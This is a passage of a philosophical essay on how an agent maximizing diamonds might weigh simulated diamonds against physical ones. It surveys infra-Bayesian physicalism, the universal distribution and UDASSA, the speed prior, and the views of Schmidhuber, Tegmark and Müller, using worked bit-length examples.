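The list of labels may be worth more to the agent than the rock itself. Whoever wrote the list had to run the simulation, so the list fixes the program's output just as a recording would, and the agent could throw away the rock without losing anything.

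The 2025 version of IBP does not change these verdicts about copies and levels, because its loss functions still depend only on y and α. But it allows the loss to rise when more programs run, so an agent could use the average over its real histories instead of the best one, or object to a simulation that contains something bad along with its diamonds.

### Counting only "baseline reality"

Kosoy and Appel briefly suggest a loss function that would count only the copies of an agent in "baseline reality". They had in mind puzzles in which a powerful predictor simulates an agent to find out what it will do. A selfish IBP agent treats the simulated copy's experiences as its own, so events in the simulation can affect its loss. Ignoring simulated copies would avoid this, but they did not define such a loss function. For a diamond maximizer, the same approach would mean giving simulated diamonds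 a weight of 0.

Since α contains no record of levels, the definition of "baseline" would have to refer to programs. The designer could define diamond using the physics of the base level. Diamonds in simulated worlds with other laws would then not count, because in the base level's physics they are only patterns of charge in a computer. But diamonds in simulated worlds with the same laws would still count, and those simulations are the most important ones for this loss function to exclude.

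A more direct approach would be to ignore any history that runs inside another real history. The agent could check whether a larger history contains a computer running a smaller one by treating the larger history as a physical state and using the bridge transform to find which programs it fixes. But the resulting loss function violates the monotonicity principle. If the world starts running a program that hosts a diamond's history, that diamond stops counting and the loss may rise.

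With the 2021 transform, the agent can never rule out that an unseen host is running. In the worst case every history has a host, so the agent has no reason to pursue diamonds. With the 2025 transform, the agent could conclude that its world has no host. But it would conclude this by default, without evidence, and an agent inside a simulation could conclude it just as confidently.

Even a correct belief about hosts would not be enough. Suppose this world is at the base level, and a computer in some unconnected universe, which nobody here could detect, simulates all of it. Then α includes the facts about both universes, but does not record that this one also exists independently of the computer. The loss function would therefore treat this world as a simulation and give no value to the diamonds in it.

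## The universal distribution as a measure of how much something exists

Infra-Bayesian physicalism cannot represent the fact that two computers run the same program, or that a world exists both on its own and inside somebody's computer. The universal distribution reflects both facts because it sums over every program that produces an object, giving shorter programs more weight. An object therefore has a larger measure when more programs produce it or when those programs are shorter. Some people interpret this measure as how much the object exists.

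### The formula

Choose a universal machine U on which no complete program is the beginning of another. The measure of an output x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p that make U print x.

Suppose exactly three programs print x: 010, 10110 and 11100. The first contributes 1/8 and the other two contribute 1/32 each, so m(x) = 3/16. This is also the probability that U prints x if coin tosses determine each bit of its program. The measures of all outputs add up to at most 1, since each sequence of tosses leads to at most one output.

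In this example, the shortest program supplies two-thirds of the total. In general, m(x) lies within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the description length of x. Each extra bit of description length therefore roughly halves an object's measure.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derived the halving from treating all programs alike, not from a preference for simplicity. Suppose every 100-bit string counts equally as a program, and the machine ignores any bits after the part it needs. A 10-bit program then has 2⁹⁰ possible endings and a 20-bit program has 2⁸⁰, so the shorter program accounts for 1,024 times as many strings. Hutter lets the maximum length grow without limit, which gives a version of the universal distribution. This argument for the weights doesn't involve diamonds, but it persuades only people who think programs are the right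 things to treat alike.

### Worlds and locators

Wei Dai (1998) considered making the probability of being a particular observer at a particular instant proportional to the universal distribution's value for that instant. He made the suggestion in *possibilities for I and Q*, a message to a mailing list about theories on which everything exists. Hal Finney, another member of the list, later combined Dai's suggestion with a principle about self-location and called the result UD + ASSA, now usually written UDASSA.

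UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a piece of conscious experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, one should think of one's present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments, with high-measure moments more likely to be selected.

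An observer-moment contains so much information that a program that stored it all and printed it would be very long. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspected that most of an observer's measure comes from programs with two parts. One part, the world program, generates a universe, and the other, the locator, picks the observer out of it. If the world program has w bits and the locator has l bits, the pair contributes 2^(−(w + l)) to the observer's measure.

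Hutter estimated the length of a locator for a person. About 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so a 75-bit number can pick out the sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one of seven billion people, for a total of 111 bits. He also guessed that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes. The shortest version might be a tenth as long, which is still 16,000 bits.

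Locators are necessary because some very short programs print every finite string. A program that prints 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on will eventually print a complete description of our universe. But a locator that picks out that description from all the others would have to be about as long as the description itself. Hutter therefore calls the counting program a theory of nothing, and ranks theories by the combined length of the world program and the locator.

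The relabelled rock fails for the same reason. To read a diamond simulation off the rock's temperatures, the locator would have to include the list of labels, which contains the whole history of the simulation. A program that printed the history without using the rock would be shorter, so the rock adds practically nothing to the diamonds' measure. Unlike the accounts of implementation, this treatment needs no boundary between acceptable and unacceptable labellings, because the number of bits a labelling adds grows with how contrived it is, from a few to billions.

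### Copies and thick hardware

Suppose a world has 2²⁰⁰ places, each with a 200-bit address, and a certain simulation runs in one of them. It contributes 2^(−(w + 200)). If 2²⁰ copies run in different places, each copy has its own address, and together they contribute

2²⁰ × 2^(−(w + 200)) = 2^(−(w + 180)).

About a million copies with addresses of equal length together contribute as much as a single copy with an address 20 bits shorter. Finney accepted that even exact copies count, so a second run of a simulation adds as much as the first.

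Adding copies to a world can't raise the total without limit. No complete locator is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the locators' own weights add up to at most 1, and everything in the world together contributes at most 2^(−w). Even if a short program generates a world with 2^m diamonds, the total stays within this bound because each diamond needs its own locator of about m bits.

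The universal distribution also makes infinite universes easier to handle. Distant places have longer addresses, and their weights shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. Another diamond still adds the weight of its address, even if every possible arrangement of carbon already exists somewhere, so an agent can rank its actions.

According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the history of the idea, Paul Christiano appears to have reinvented the theory in 2011. He applied it to a computer two atoms thick that can be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. Before the split, one locator points to the upper layer and another to the lower layer, and both still work afterwards. The thick computer therefore counts twice as much as a thin one, and splitting it doesn't change the total.

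Christiano thought the alternative was worse. If dividing the computer doubled the simulation's value, somebody would have to say when during the division the doubling happened, which is as hard to settle as it is in Bostrom's thought experiments with insulation. It would also be unclear whether two separate computers become one if they regularly compare their states.

Duration matters as well as thickness, because an address specifies both a time and a place, so a simulation that takes twice as long occupies twice as many addresses. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concluded that we should be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturized or greatly sped-up minds, unless such minds were numerous enough to make up for their size and speed. An agent that weighted simulated diamonds this way would gain nothing by making its computers smaller or faster.

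If someone removes one of the computer's two layers, the simulation loses half of its measure, even though every signal in the remaining layer stays the same. The agent would also have to accept the odd conclusion that this is exactly as bad as a 50% chance of losing the whole simulation.

Thick hardware counts double only if the shortest locators point to pieces of matter or regions of space, and nobody has shown that they do. A locator could instead find the computer at an early time and then follow it as an object. If the computer later lost a layer, the same locator would keep following what was left, so the measure would hardly change. Splitting the computer in half would still affect the measure, because the locator would need an extra bit to specify which half to follow.

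### Giving up the assumption about observers

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, explained why he had abandoned the theory. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer. He rolls a ten-sided die and will support your family if you correctly guess whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The universe in which the die shows 0 then contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine universes contain one each, so you should be 91% sure that it shows 0. Dai would still say that it doesn't, because this answer supports his family in nine universes out of ten.

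Finney replied that he would make the same choice even if the copies lived on for days and became different people. In that case it seems compelling that you probably belong to the larger group, so he doubted that the choice counted against the probability. Dai answered that if people ignore the probability, they don't need it. They can consider the measures of the outcomes they care about without asking which observer they are.

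This simplifies matters for a diamond maximizer, which can drop the self-selection assumption and keep the universal distribution because it cares about diamonds and not about which observer it is. Dai moved to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan for all situations in advance instead of revising its beliefs about which situation it is in. A separate question is whether the measure then describes how much things exist or only how much someone cares about them.

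### A carbon diamond and a simulated one

The following diamond example is an inference from Dai's and Finney's formula, since neither proposal was about diamonds, and its bit lengths are invented. A program for the base level takes 500 bits, and a 200-bit locator picks out one carbon diamond. A computer at the base level simulates another world that also contains a diamond.

A program can reach the simulated diamond in two obvious ways. It can generate the base level, find the computer, decode its memory and find the diamond in the simulated world, or it can generate the simulated world directly, without the computer.

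| Route | Parts of the program | Total bits | Contribution relative to the carbon diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon diamond | 500 for the base level, 200 to find the diamond | 700 | 1 |
| Simulated diamond, through the computer | 500 for the base level, 180 to find the computer, 60 to decode its memory, 150 to find the diamond | 890 | 2⁻¹⁹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Simulated diamond, directly | 600 for the simulated world, 150 to find the diamond | 750 | 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

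The simulated diamond's measure is the sum of the last two contributions. Nearly all of it comes from the direct program, which produces the same diamond whether or not anybody at the base level runs the simulation, so switching off the computer removes only about 7 parts in 10⁴³. The direct program's contribution is the same however long it takes to run, because the universal distribution, unlike the speed prior, does not penalize long running times.

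The weight w of a simulated diamond is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁰ when comparing how much the diamonds exist, but 2⁻¹⁹⁰ when an agent at the base level is deciding what to build, because only the 890-bit route depends on the decision. If the agent is choosing between one carbon diamond and a simulation with 1,000 diamonds, it should make the carbon diamond, which adds 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, while the simulation adds about 2⁻⁸⁸⁰.

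Putting more diamonds into the simulation can't reverse this. The weights of the locators inside the simulated world add up to at most 1, so all the simulated diamonds together contribute at most 2⁻⁷⁴⁰ through the computer, about a trillionth of what one carbon diamond contributes. To match one carbon diamond, the agent would have to build about a trillion such computers, or one that was a trillion times thicker, and fill the simulated worlds with diamonds.

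An agent inside the simulated world has more influence over that world's diamonds. Both routes generate the agent along with its surroundings, so a diamond it makes there adds about 2⁻⁷⁵⁰ to the measure. The agent has hardly any reason to care whether it is living in somebody's computer, because most of the measure of its diamonds comes from the direct route either way.

These results would change if the simulated world had no short program of its own. Suppose its designers copied the layout of a real city into its starting arrangement. A program that generates the simulated world directly would have to contain every detail of the city, while one that goes through the computer would not, because the history of the base level already produces those details. The direct program is shorter only if it takes less than 740 bits, the length needed to generate the base level, find the computer and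 decode its memory. A simulation therefore gets most of its measure from being run in the base level if it is full of copied details, but not if its laws and starting arrangement are simple.

Chance events make the difference between the routes larger. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a locator also has to specify a branch. Finney worried that this would take so much information that a many-worlds universe would contribute almost nothing to any observer's measure. In response, Christiano proposed a program that picks a branch at random with Born-rule probabilities. If the branches that contain an object have a total probability of p, the program's contribution to the object's measure is multiplied by p, which is equivalent to adding log₂(1/p) bits. Hutter adds a similar term for every theory that involves chance, so many-worlds is at no special disadvantage.

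Suppose the branches containing both the carbon diamond and the computer have a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Specifying the carbon diamond now takes 1,700 bits, and specifying the simulated diamond through the computer takes 1,890. If the simulated world is deterministic, specifying the simulated diamond directly still takes 750 bits. The simulated diamond then has 2⁹⁵⁰ times the measure of the carbon one, but an agent at the base level should still make the carbon diamond, because making it adds 2¹⁹⁰ times as much measure as making the simulated one.

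### A crystal that is easy to print

The example leaves out a much shorter program. A perfect diamond lattice repeats a cell of eight atoms, so a program can print a description of it without generating a world. If this program is 100 bits long, it contributes 2⁶⁰⁰ times as much as the route to the carbon diamond. Most of the diamond's measure would then come from a program that contains no physics, computer or history.

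The universal distribution also measures patterns, wherever they occur. If the carbon diamond and the simulated one have exactly the same description, they are a single output with a single measure, and the programs for both contribute to it. It would then make no sense to ask how much one diamond exists compared with the other, and one could only compare how much the programs for each contribute.

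Observers mostly avoid this problem because their descriptions are long and complicated. Even so, Finney admitted that his principle seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3. He answered that we have to restrict our attention to objects similar to us in nature and complexity. A diamond maximizer can't make the same restriction, because a pure crystal is one of the simplest objects it could have been given as a goal.

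The designer could require a complete record of each diamond, including the motion of every atom. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, and their thermal motion is irregular, so no short program is likely to print the record directly. A program that generates a world and locates the diamond in it would be much shorter. But requiring a complete record helps least with simulated diamonds, which may be perfect, motionless crystals.

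The designer could also require every program to generate a world first, but a universe containing only a motionless lattice would qualify unless the definition excluded it. To exclude it, the designer would have to list the acceptable laws of physics, as in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and that list would then determine which diamonds count.

The most promising solution is to ignore whatever the agent can't change. The printing program and the direct route to the simulated diamond contribute the same amount whichever action the agent takes, so they cancel out of every comparison between actions. This gives the agent sensible reasons to act, but it gives up much of the original idea, because the agent now cares only about the small part of the measure that its actions can affect, rather than how much diamond exists in total.

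### Choosing a locator

These calculations assume that a short program divides into two separate parts, one that generates a world and a locator that picks out something in it. Finney strongly suspected this but did not prove it. A program might save space by using the same bits in both parts. For example, it could reuse the code that generates the world as an address in that world, which would give one place a very short locator for no physical reason.

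Even when the division is clean, the value of a diamond depends on which kind of locator is shortest. Suppose a locator lists all the diamonds in the world and selects the nth, instead of using a 200-bit address. The rule for recognizing diamonds takes 100 bits. If the world has only one diamond, the locator needs no further information, so the diamond contributes 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. If there are 1,024 diamonds, the locator needs ten more bits to choose one, so each contributes 2⁻⁶¹⁰ and the total is still 2⁻⁶⁰⁰.

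With such locators, the agent has good reason to make the first diamond and almost none to make a second. Each new diamond still adds 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ through its 200-bit address, but it would take 2¹⁰⁰ more diamonds to match the first one's contribution. Whether copies count in practice therefore depends on which locators are available, although Finney treated the counting of copies as inherent in the universal distribution.

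Locators can also give identical diamonds different weights. Suppose 1,000 identical diamonds are in numbered vaults, and the shortest locator for each uses its vault's number in binary. The number 1 takes one bit and the number 1,000 takes ten, so the diamond in vault 1 counts 512 times as much as the one in vault 1,000. An agent that weighted diamonds this way would let the 500 in the last vaults burn to save the one in vault 1.

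A defender could reply that vault numbers are unlikely to give the shortest locators. Since nobody knows what the shortest ones are, an agent has no reason to prefer any particular vault and should weight them equally. This is sensible for 1,000 vaults, but it relies on the agent's ignorance rather than on the measure. It also fails for an infinite row of vaults, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't have a finite total. The measure handles infinite universes by weighting locations unequally, which is also why it favours some vaults over others.

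The formula is exact, but in practice it gives very little guidance about particular cases. Working out what it implies for two diamonds, let alone a real computer, requires finding the shortest of all possible programs. People usually consider only the few that come to mind, which can mislead them. For example, the thick-hardware result came from imagining locators that point to layers of atoms, though it sounds like a discovery about computers.

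### What an agent could calculate

No program can calculate m(x) for every x, just as none can calculate K(x) for every x. But a computer can approach m(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding the contribution of each one that prints x. Finney thought this approximation might be good enough, although he knew of no bound on the remaining error.

The error matters for the simulated diamond. By running programs, an agent can confirm that 890 bits are enough to reach the diamond through the computer, but it generally can't rule out a shorter program. If someone shortened that route by 141 bits without shortening the direct one, the route through the computer would become the shorter of the two, and most of the diamond's measure would then depend on the computer.

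*An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* gives a proof, not yet peer-reviewed, that a program can approximate a weighted mixture of all computable probability distributions, with estimates that converge to the right values in the limit. The post suggests using this mixture instead of the universal distribution to predict sequences. But an agent that has to act at a given time still wouldn't know how close its current estimate was.

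In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai used a thought experiment to raise a different problem. Aliens offer to sell boxes that solve the halting problem by telling whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do for all programs. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. An AI programmed with UDASSA still blocks the sale, because the universal distribution gives such boxes a probability of zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. By the same reasoning, diamonds in a world with uncomputable physics would have no measure. Hutter explicitly assumes that the world is computable, which may well be true, but an agent that can never revise this assumption takes a considerable risk.

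### Which universal machine?

Every length in the diamond example depends on the choice of universal machine, and adding c bits to only one route changes the ratio between the routes' weights by a factor of 2^c. Finding the computer and decoding its memory used to take 240 bits, but suppose a new machine has a built-in 20-bit instruction that does both. The route through the computer now takes 500 + 20 + 150 = 670 bits, 30 fewer than the carbon diamond. One simulated diamond therefore contributes about a billion times as much as one carbon diamond, so the agent should build the computer.

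Defenders of the universal distribution usually reply that the choice of machine makes little difference in the long run. This is a good reply for prediction, because a learner with a badly chosen machine makes a limited amount of extra error and, after enough observations, predicts about as well as any other. But no experiment could show that a simulated diamond should have had a weight of 2⁻¹⁹⁰ instead of 2³⁰. Observations also can't change the relative odds of two hypotheses that always predict the same observations, such as a base-level world and a perfect simulation of it.

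Finney saw that this was a serious problem even for observers, because the choice of machine could change whether a coin is more likely to land heads or tails. He hoped one machine would eventually prove to be the obvious standard, with all others as variations on it, but admitted this seemed unlikely. Müller later tried to average over all machines but found no stable answer.

The agent could restrict itself to simple machines without special instructions for finding computers. This would exclude the most blatantly rigged machines, but it would not settle the diamond example unless the remaining machines agreed to within 190 bits. Two reasonable machines could easily differ by more than that, since a compiler from one to the other might take several hundred bits.

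## Views on which every computation or structure exists

The universal distribution gives weight to programs that nobody runs, such as the one that generates the simulated diamond's world directly. This weight is easier to accept if every world exists, because it is unclear why such a program should matter if only one world does.

Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, describes one short program that runs every other program. Tegmark, in *The Mathematical Universe* (2008), argues that every mathematical structure exists and that nothing has to run it. Müller, in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), derives the external world from the momentary states of agents.

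| View | What exists at bottom | Must something run? | Source of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | Every computable history | Yes, one short program | Shares of running time |
| Tegmark | Every mathematical structure, or every computable one | No | None in the view itself |
| Müller | Patterns that one can be at a given moment | No | The probability of the next pattern |

### One program that runs all the others

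Schmidhuber assumes that the whole history of our universe has a finite description. He doesn't think quantum physics rules this out, because a short pseudo-random number generator could produce its apparent randomness. If our history is the output of a program, other programs produce other histories, and a single program can run them all.

A machine that runs every program has to divide its time among them, because if it ran them one after another, the first program that never halts would block the rest. In the scheme Schmidhuber calls SIMPLE, program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so program k gets one step in 2^k for as long as it runs.

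The counting program in Hutter's argument, which lists all strings, writes roughly a trillion of them before it reaches a string of 40 ones. SIMPLE produces that string much faster, in a fixed multiple of 40 steps, because one of its programs only prints ones.

His best version, FAST, works in phases, and in phase i it runs every program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i−l) instructions. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million instructions and a 20-bit program about a thousand. The next phase restarts every program and gives each one twice as much time. FAST can be an enormous improvement over SIMPLE, which gives the millionth program on its list one step in 2^1,000,000. If that program is 20 bits long, FAST gives it about a millionth of each phase.

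An inhabitant of one of these worlds might build a computer and run FAST on it. Schmidhuber points out that if a computer can calculate the first n steps of the inhabitant's world in time proportional to n, the inner worlds run slower than the outer ones only by a constant factor, not exponentially. He concludes that the "Great Programmer" who started the outer program would not be superior to certain programmers living inside it.

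If FAST is running somewhere, it computes every simulation anyone could run, with any number of diamonds, and repeats each one in every later phase. The number of simulated diamonds is then infinite whatever the agent does. But Schmidhuber gives no evidence that FAST is running anywhere, and his theorems require only that our history was drawn from some describable probability distribution.

### Every mathematical structure

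Tegmark assumes that an external reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of it should then make sense to beings with no human concepts, so it can't rely on words such as "particle" or "field". That leaves only abstract entities and the relations between them, which mathematicians call a structure. The whole numbers with addition are a simple example. Mathematicians also treat two structures as the same if their relations match exactly. Tegmark concludes that our world is the structure it matches, which is his mathematical universe hypothesis. He sees no reason why only this structure should exist physically, so he holds that all structures do.

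Even if a description matches a world exactly, it may not be that world. It might capture every relation between things in the world but leave out the things themselves, just as a simulation of baking produces no bread.

Tegmark also proposed a narrower version, the computable universe hypothesis, under which the only structures that exist are those whose relations can be calculated by programs guaranteed to halt. This avoids some problems with undecidable statements, but Tegmark admits that nearly all successful theories in physics violate it because they use continuous quantities.

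On either version, a structure contains its whole history at once, so no computer has to produce each moment from the previous one. Tegmark argues that a simulation therefore describes a world but does not create it. On his view, storing the description in a file without ever running it, or deleting the file, would make no difference to the world's inhabitants.

A simulation of 1,000 diamonds therefore adds no diamonds to what exists. Making a carbon diamond adds none either, because the structure in which the agent makes one also exists regardless of what anyone does.

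### From "everything exists" to "nothing I do matters"

The same reasoning applies to every action. Spelled out, the argument is as follows.

1. Every computation exists.
2. Every possible history of a world, with any number of diamonds in it, is a computation.
3. Mathematics alone settles which computations exist, so no action changes this.
4. The agent's goal depends only on which diamonds exist.
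5. Therefore, no action makes any difference to the agent's goal.

The same applies to Tegmark's view, with "structure" in place of "computation". Bostrom's infinite universe led to a similar result, but only because random processes in it produced every brain state. On the views in this section, the result would hold even if our own universe were small and orderly.

*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of Müller's paper, makes a similar point about space colonization. Some people want humanity to colonize the galaxy so that many more conscious lives can exist. Müller replies that their arguments usually assume only one of the infinitely many possible worlds is real.

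Most replies to the argument reject the premise about the agent's goal. The agent can weight diamonds by a measure, which can make the same diamond count more in one history than in another. But the measure of each program is also a mathematical fact that no action changes, so it takes an example to show how the weighting helps.

Suppose a 500-bit program generates the agent's world, and the agent is deciding whether to make a diamond. A second program runs the same laws but adds an exception that makes the agent's body do the opposite of what the agent decides. The exception takes 200 bits, mostly to specify the place and time. Both programs exist whatever the agent does.

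| Decision | History from the 500-bit program | History from the 700-bit program | Diamonds, each counted once | Diamonds, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the diamond | Diamond | No diamond | 1 | 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| Don't make it | No diamond | Diamond | 1 | 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ |

If every history counts equally, the exception cancels the effect of the agent's decision. If each history has a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the length of its program, making the diamond is better by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. The agent is part of the computation and does not change either program's weight, but its decision determines whether the diamond is in the heavier history or the lighter one.

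Someone could object that the agent never had a choice, because the 500-bit program's history is a mathematical fact too, but this objection applies equally to a single deterministic world. *Law without law* (2017), where Müller first set out his theory, similarly says that free will is no more of a problem in the theory than in classical mechanics, and that people still have to decide what to do tomorrow.

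Worlds also don't become equally easy to specify just because one short program generates them all. As with Hutter's counting program, the locator has to supply the bits that the short program leaves out. It usually needs about 600 bits to find the world of a 600-bit program and about 2,000 bits to find the world of a 2,000-bit program, so the simpler world keeps its 1,400-bit advantage.

David Lewis, who held that every possible world exists, gave a different answer in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He accepted that the total amount of good across all worlds never changes, but he thought that people mainly care about themselves and those who share their world. A diamond maximizer could likewise count only the diamonds in its own world. This works well if the maximizer lives in exactly one world. If a perfect simulation of that world also exists, the maximizer's experiences fit both,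 and "its own world" may not refer to either one.

### Why Tegmark's view needs weights from elsewhere

Tegmark's hypothesis does not include the weights that the reply needs. On his view, all structures exist in the same sense, so none exists more than another. Equal weights, the obvious way to treat them alike, fail for infinitely many structures, as they did for the infinite row of vaults.

Unequal weights need a further principle. Suppose someone numbers the computable structures 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the nth one a weight of 2^(−n). If our world is number 10, its weight is about 1/1,000, but swapping it with number 1 raises its weight to 1/2. Nothing in the hypothesis favours one numbering over the other, because both lists contain the same structures.

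Tegmark recognizes this as a serious unsolved problem and hopes that the computable version makes it easier. It helps in one respect, because computable structures have finite descriptions, so one can weight them by description length. But these weights come from the universal distribution, which depends on the choice of universal machine. The same rule can't cover the full hypothesis, which includes more structures than there are finite descriptions.

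Without weights, Tegmark's view gives an agent no reason to prefer making one carbon diamond to simulating 1,000, or to prefer either to doing nothing. If the agent adopts Lewis's answer and counts only diamonds in its own structure, it should make the carbon diamond, because a computer in that structure would only describe the 1,000 diamonds. If it weights structures by description length, it should still make the carbon diamond in the earlier example, but for the different reasons given there.

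### Charging for running time

Schmidhuber's view does suggest weights of its own, because a computer that runs every program has to divide its time. He proposes that the total probability of everything that the fastest method can't compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so each phase gets half the probability. The resulting speed prior is

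S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × Sᵢ(x), summed over all phases i,

where Sᵢ(x) adds up 2^(−length(p)) over the programs p whose output begins with x by the end of their time in phase i.

A program of l bits that needs t steps first succeeds in phase l + log₂ t. Adding up its contributions from that phase onwards gives

2 × 2^(−2l) / t.

Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight. Length lowers the weight twice, because a longer program is less likely to come up in a series of coin tosses and also gets less time in each phase.

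Unlike the universal distribution, the speed prior implies that the probability of our universe lasting 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^(−n), and that infinite futures have probability zero. Schmidhuber also predicts from it that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program computes. Finding such a pattern would be striking evidence, but failing to find one would not show that none exists.

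Schmidhuber's formula implies that slow simulations receive less weight, though he does not discuss this. Suppose a carbon diamond forms at the base level after t steps. A computer there simulates a similar world from its beginning, a million times more slowly than the base level runs, and a diamond forms after t simulated steps. A program that reaches the simulated diamond through the base level has to run for about a million times as long, so its weight falls by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9). If a computer in the simulated world runs another simulation with the same slowdown, the reduction for a diamond there is about 40 bits relative to the base level.

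The number of extra bits depends on when the diamond appears in the history of the base level, not directly on how many levels down it is. Suppose someone starts the simulation when the base level is 13.8 billion years old, and the diamond forms after one simulated year. At a millionth of normal speed, that takes a million years, which adds about 0.007 per cent to the age of the base level and about 0.0001 bits. Each level adds twenty bits only if its simulation repeats a history as long as its host's.

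The choice between diamonds depends less on running time than on the speed prior counting length twice. Reaching the simulated diamond through the computer took 190 bits more than reaching the carbon one. Doubling makes this 380 bits, and slowness adds up to 20 more. Having 1,000 simulated diamonds offsets only about ten bits, so the agent should make the carbon diamond.

The reason for giving less weight to slower computations is weaker than the mathematics. It is natural to suppose that a real machine running all the programs has limited time, but if structures simply exist, as Tegmark believes, no machine spends time computing them. Even with a real machine, the weights depend on how it schedules the programs. SIMPLE gives each program a share of the machine's time that depends on the program's place in a list. Schmidhuber prefers FAST because it is more efficient, but that doesn't show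 that FAST produced our world.

### Agents without a world

Müller wants a theory that answers questions such as "If doctors scan my brain and simulate it, will I wake up in the simulation?" An outside observer can't check the answer, because the simulated person will claim to have woken up either way. Physics describes the body and the computer but does not give a probability for what the patient will experience.

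His theory has two postulates. The first is that there is a set of self states, the patterns an agent can be at a given moment, and that everything true of the agent at that moment depends on its self state. The second is that an agent in self state x will next be in self state y with the probability that an ideal method of prediction would assign to y given x.

A self state includes unconscious memories as well as experiences, but it does not include a location. If the same pattern occurs in several brains, the agent is not any one of those brains. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, compare this to the number five, which is not specifically the number of fingers on your left hand or the number on your right.

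In the simplest version, the bit model, each self state is a string of bits, and one more bit arrives at every moment. The probability that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is a relative of the universal distribution. After a long row of ones, for example, another one is almost certain. McQueen and Müller stress that the theory does not claim that any machine is running or that the universe is a computation. Programs appear only in the definition of the probabilities.

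In this account, the external world follows from a theorem. Let μ be the probability distribution over an agent's states in some computable world W, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the probabilities of the agent's future states converge to those in W as the agent accumulates bits. Everything then happens to the agent as if it lived in W, and simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones.

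The bit model is unrealistic because its agents never forget anything. The slides of a 2026 talk, also called *Algorithmic idealism*, announce a successor called the "Parfit graph model" for 2026 or 2027 but give no details.

### Closed, open and switched-off simulations

*Law without law* considers a simulated guinea pig called Alice, who is about to undergo a painful medical procedure in the simulation. In the first case, the simulation is closed, so nothing from outside affects it after it starts, except perhaps random bits.

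While Alice's state is still simple, it contains too little information to single out the simulated world. Her own chance of suffering may then be close to zero even if the simulation is certain to show her in pain. Müller originally called such a simulated creature a "probabilistic zombie" but now prefers "changeling", because the earlier name suggested that the creature was unconscious.

When Alice's state has become complex enough, her own chances of what she experiences next match the simulation. They match because the simulated world exists mathematically as a simple process, and they would be the same if nobody had run the simulation. Müller concludes that running a closed simulation only displays a world. He compares it to watching a documentary about a war, which does not harm the soldiers in it.

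An open simulation receives information from outside, such as from programmers who keep intervening or people who talk to Alice. The shortest explanation of her states must then include both the simulation and the outer world. The people outside become part of the process that determines her future, so they can really harm her. A physical guinea pig is an extreme case of an open simulation, with its brain as the hardware. Müller expects a gradual transition between open and closed simulations and thinks a simulation with a little interference might still be effectively closed.

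According to Müller, switching off a closed simulation does not kill anyone in it, because the simulated world on its own is still the best explanation of the inhabitants' states. In the 2026 version, Müller notes that switching it off changes the inhabitants' chances by an "unimaginably tiny amount", because it removes one possible explanation, an outer world that simulates theirs. Switching off the computer in the diamond example had a similarly tiny effect on the simulated diamond's measure.

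These conclusions have not changed since 2017, but *Algorithmic Idealism* adds a case that complicates them. Charlie lives in a closed simulation, and someone who has been watching her places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Charlie's self state did not lead to any rabbit, so she will probably continue to experience her old world, and the figure on the screen who sees the rabbit is no longer her.

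A sudden intervention therefore does not affect most of Charlie's future. Yet Müller insists that the changeling is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers her past. So if the programmer had sent a torturer instead of a rabbit, a conscious creature would be in pain. It is hard to see why that pain would be harmless just because this was an unlikely future for Charlie, and the same doubt applies to torturing Alice while her state is still simple.

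### The simulation hypothesis and the two diamonds

*Algorithmic Idealism* rejects the assumption in Bostrom's simulation argument that you are probably simulated if many more beings are simulated than not. It holds that your future depends on what ideal prediction would infer from your self state, not on how many copies of that state exist. You should therefore expect ordinary life to continue, without interventions by a simulator such as the Moon turning into your creator's face.

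Müller regards "I am in base reality" and "I am in a perfect, closed simulation of it" as equally meaningless, because an agent is not in either. Being in a simulation makes a difference only if information enters it from outside, so a diamond maximizer that wonders whether its own carbon is simulated has nothing to find out if the simulation is closed.

The number of copies has little effect for the same reason that a relabelled rock adds little to the universal distribution. *Law without law* considers a universe with one ordinary observer and 10⁹⁰ brains briefly assembled by random fluctuations. A rule that searches the fluctuations at random will almost never find the observer's exact pattern, and a rule that searches for that pattern must contain a full description of it, which makes the rule too long to have much weight. By similar reasoning, running a closed simulation a second time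 would hardly change the chances of anyone in it.

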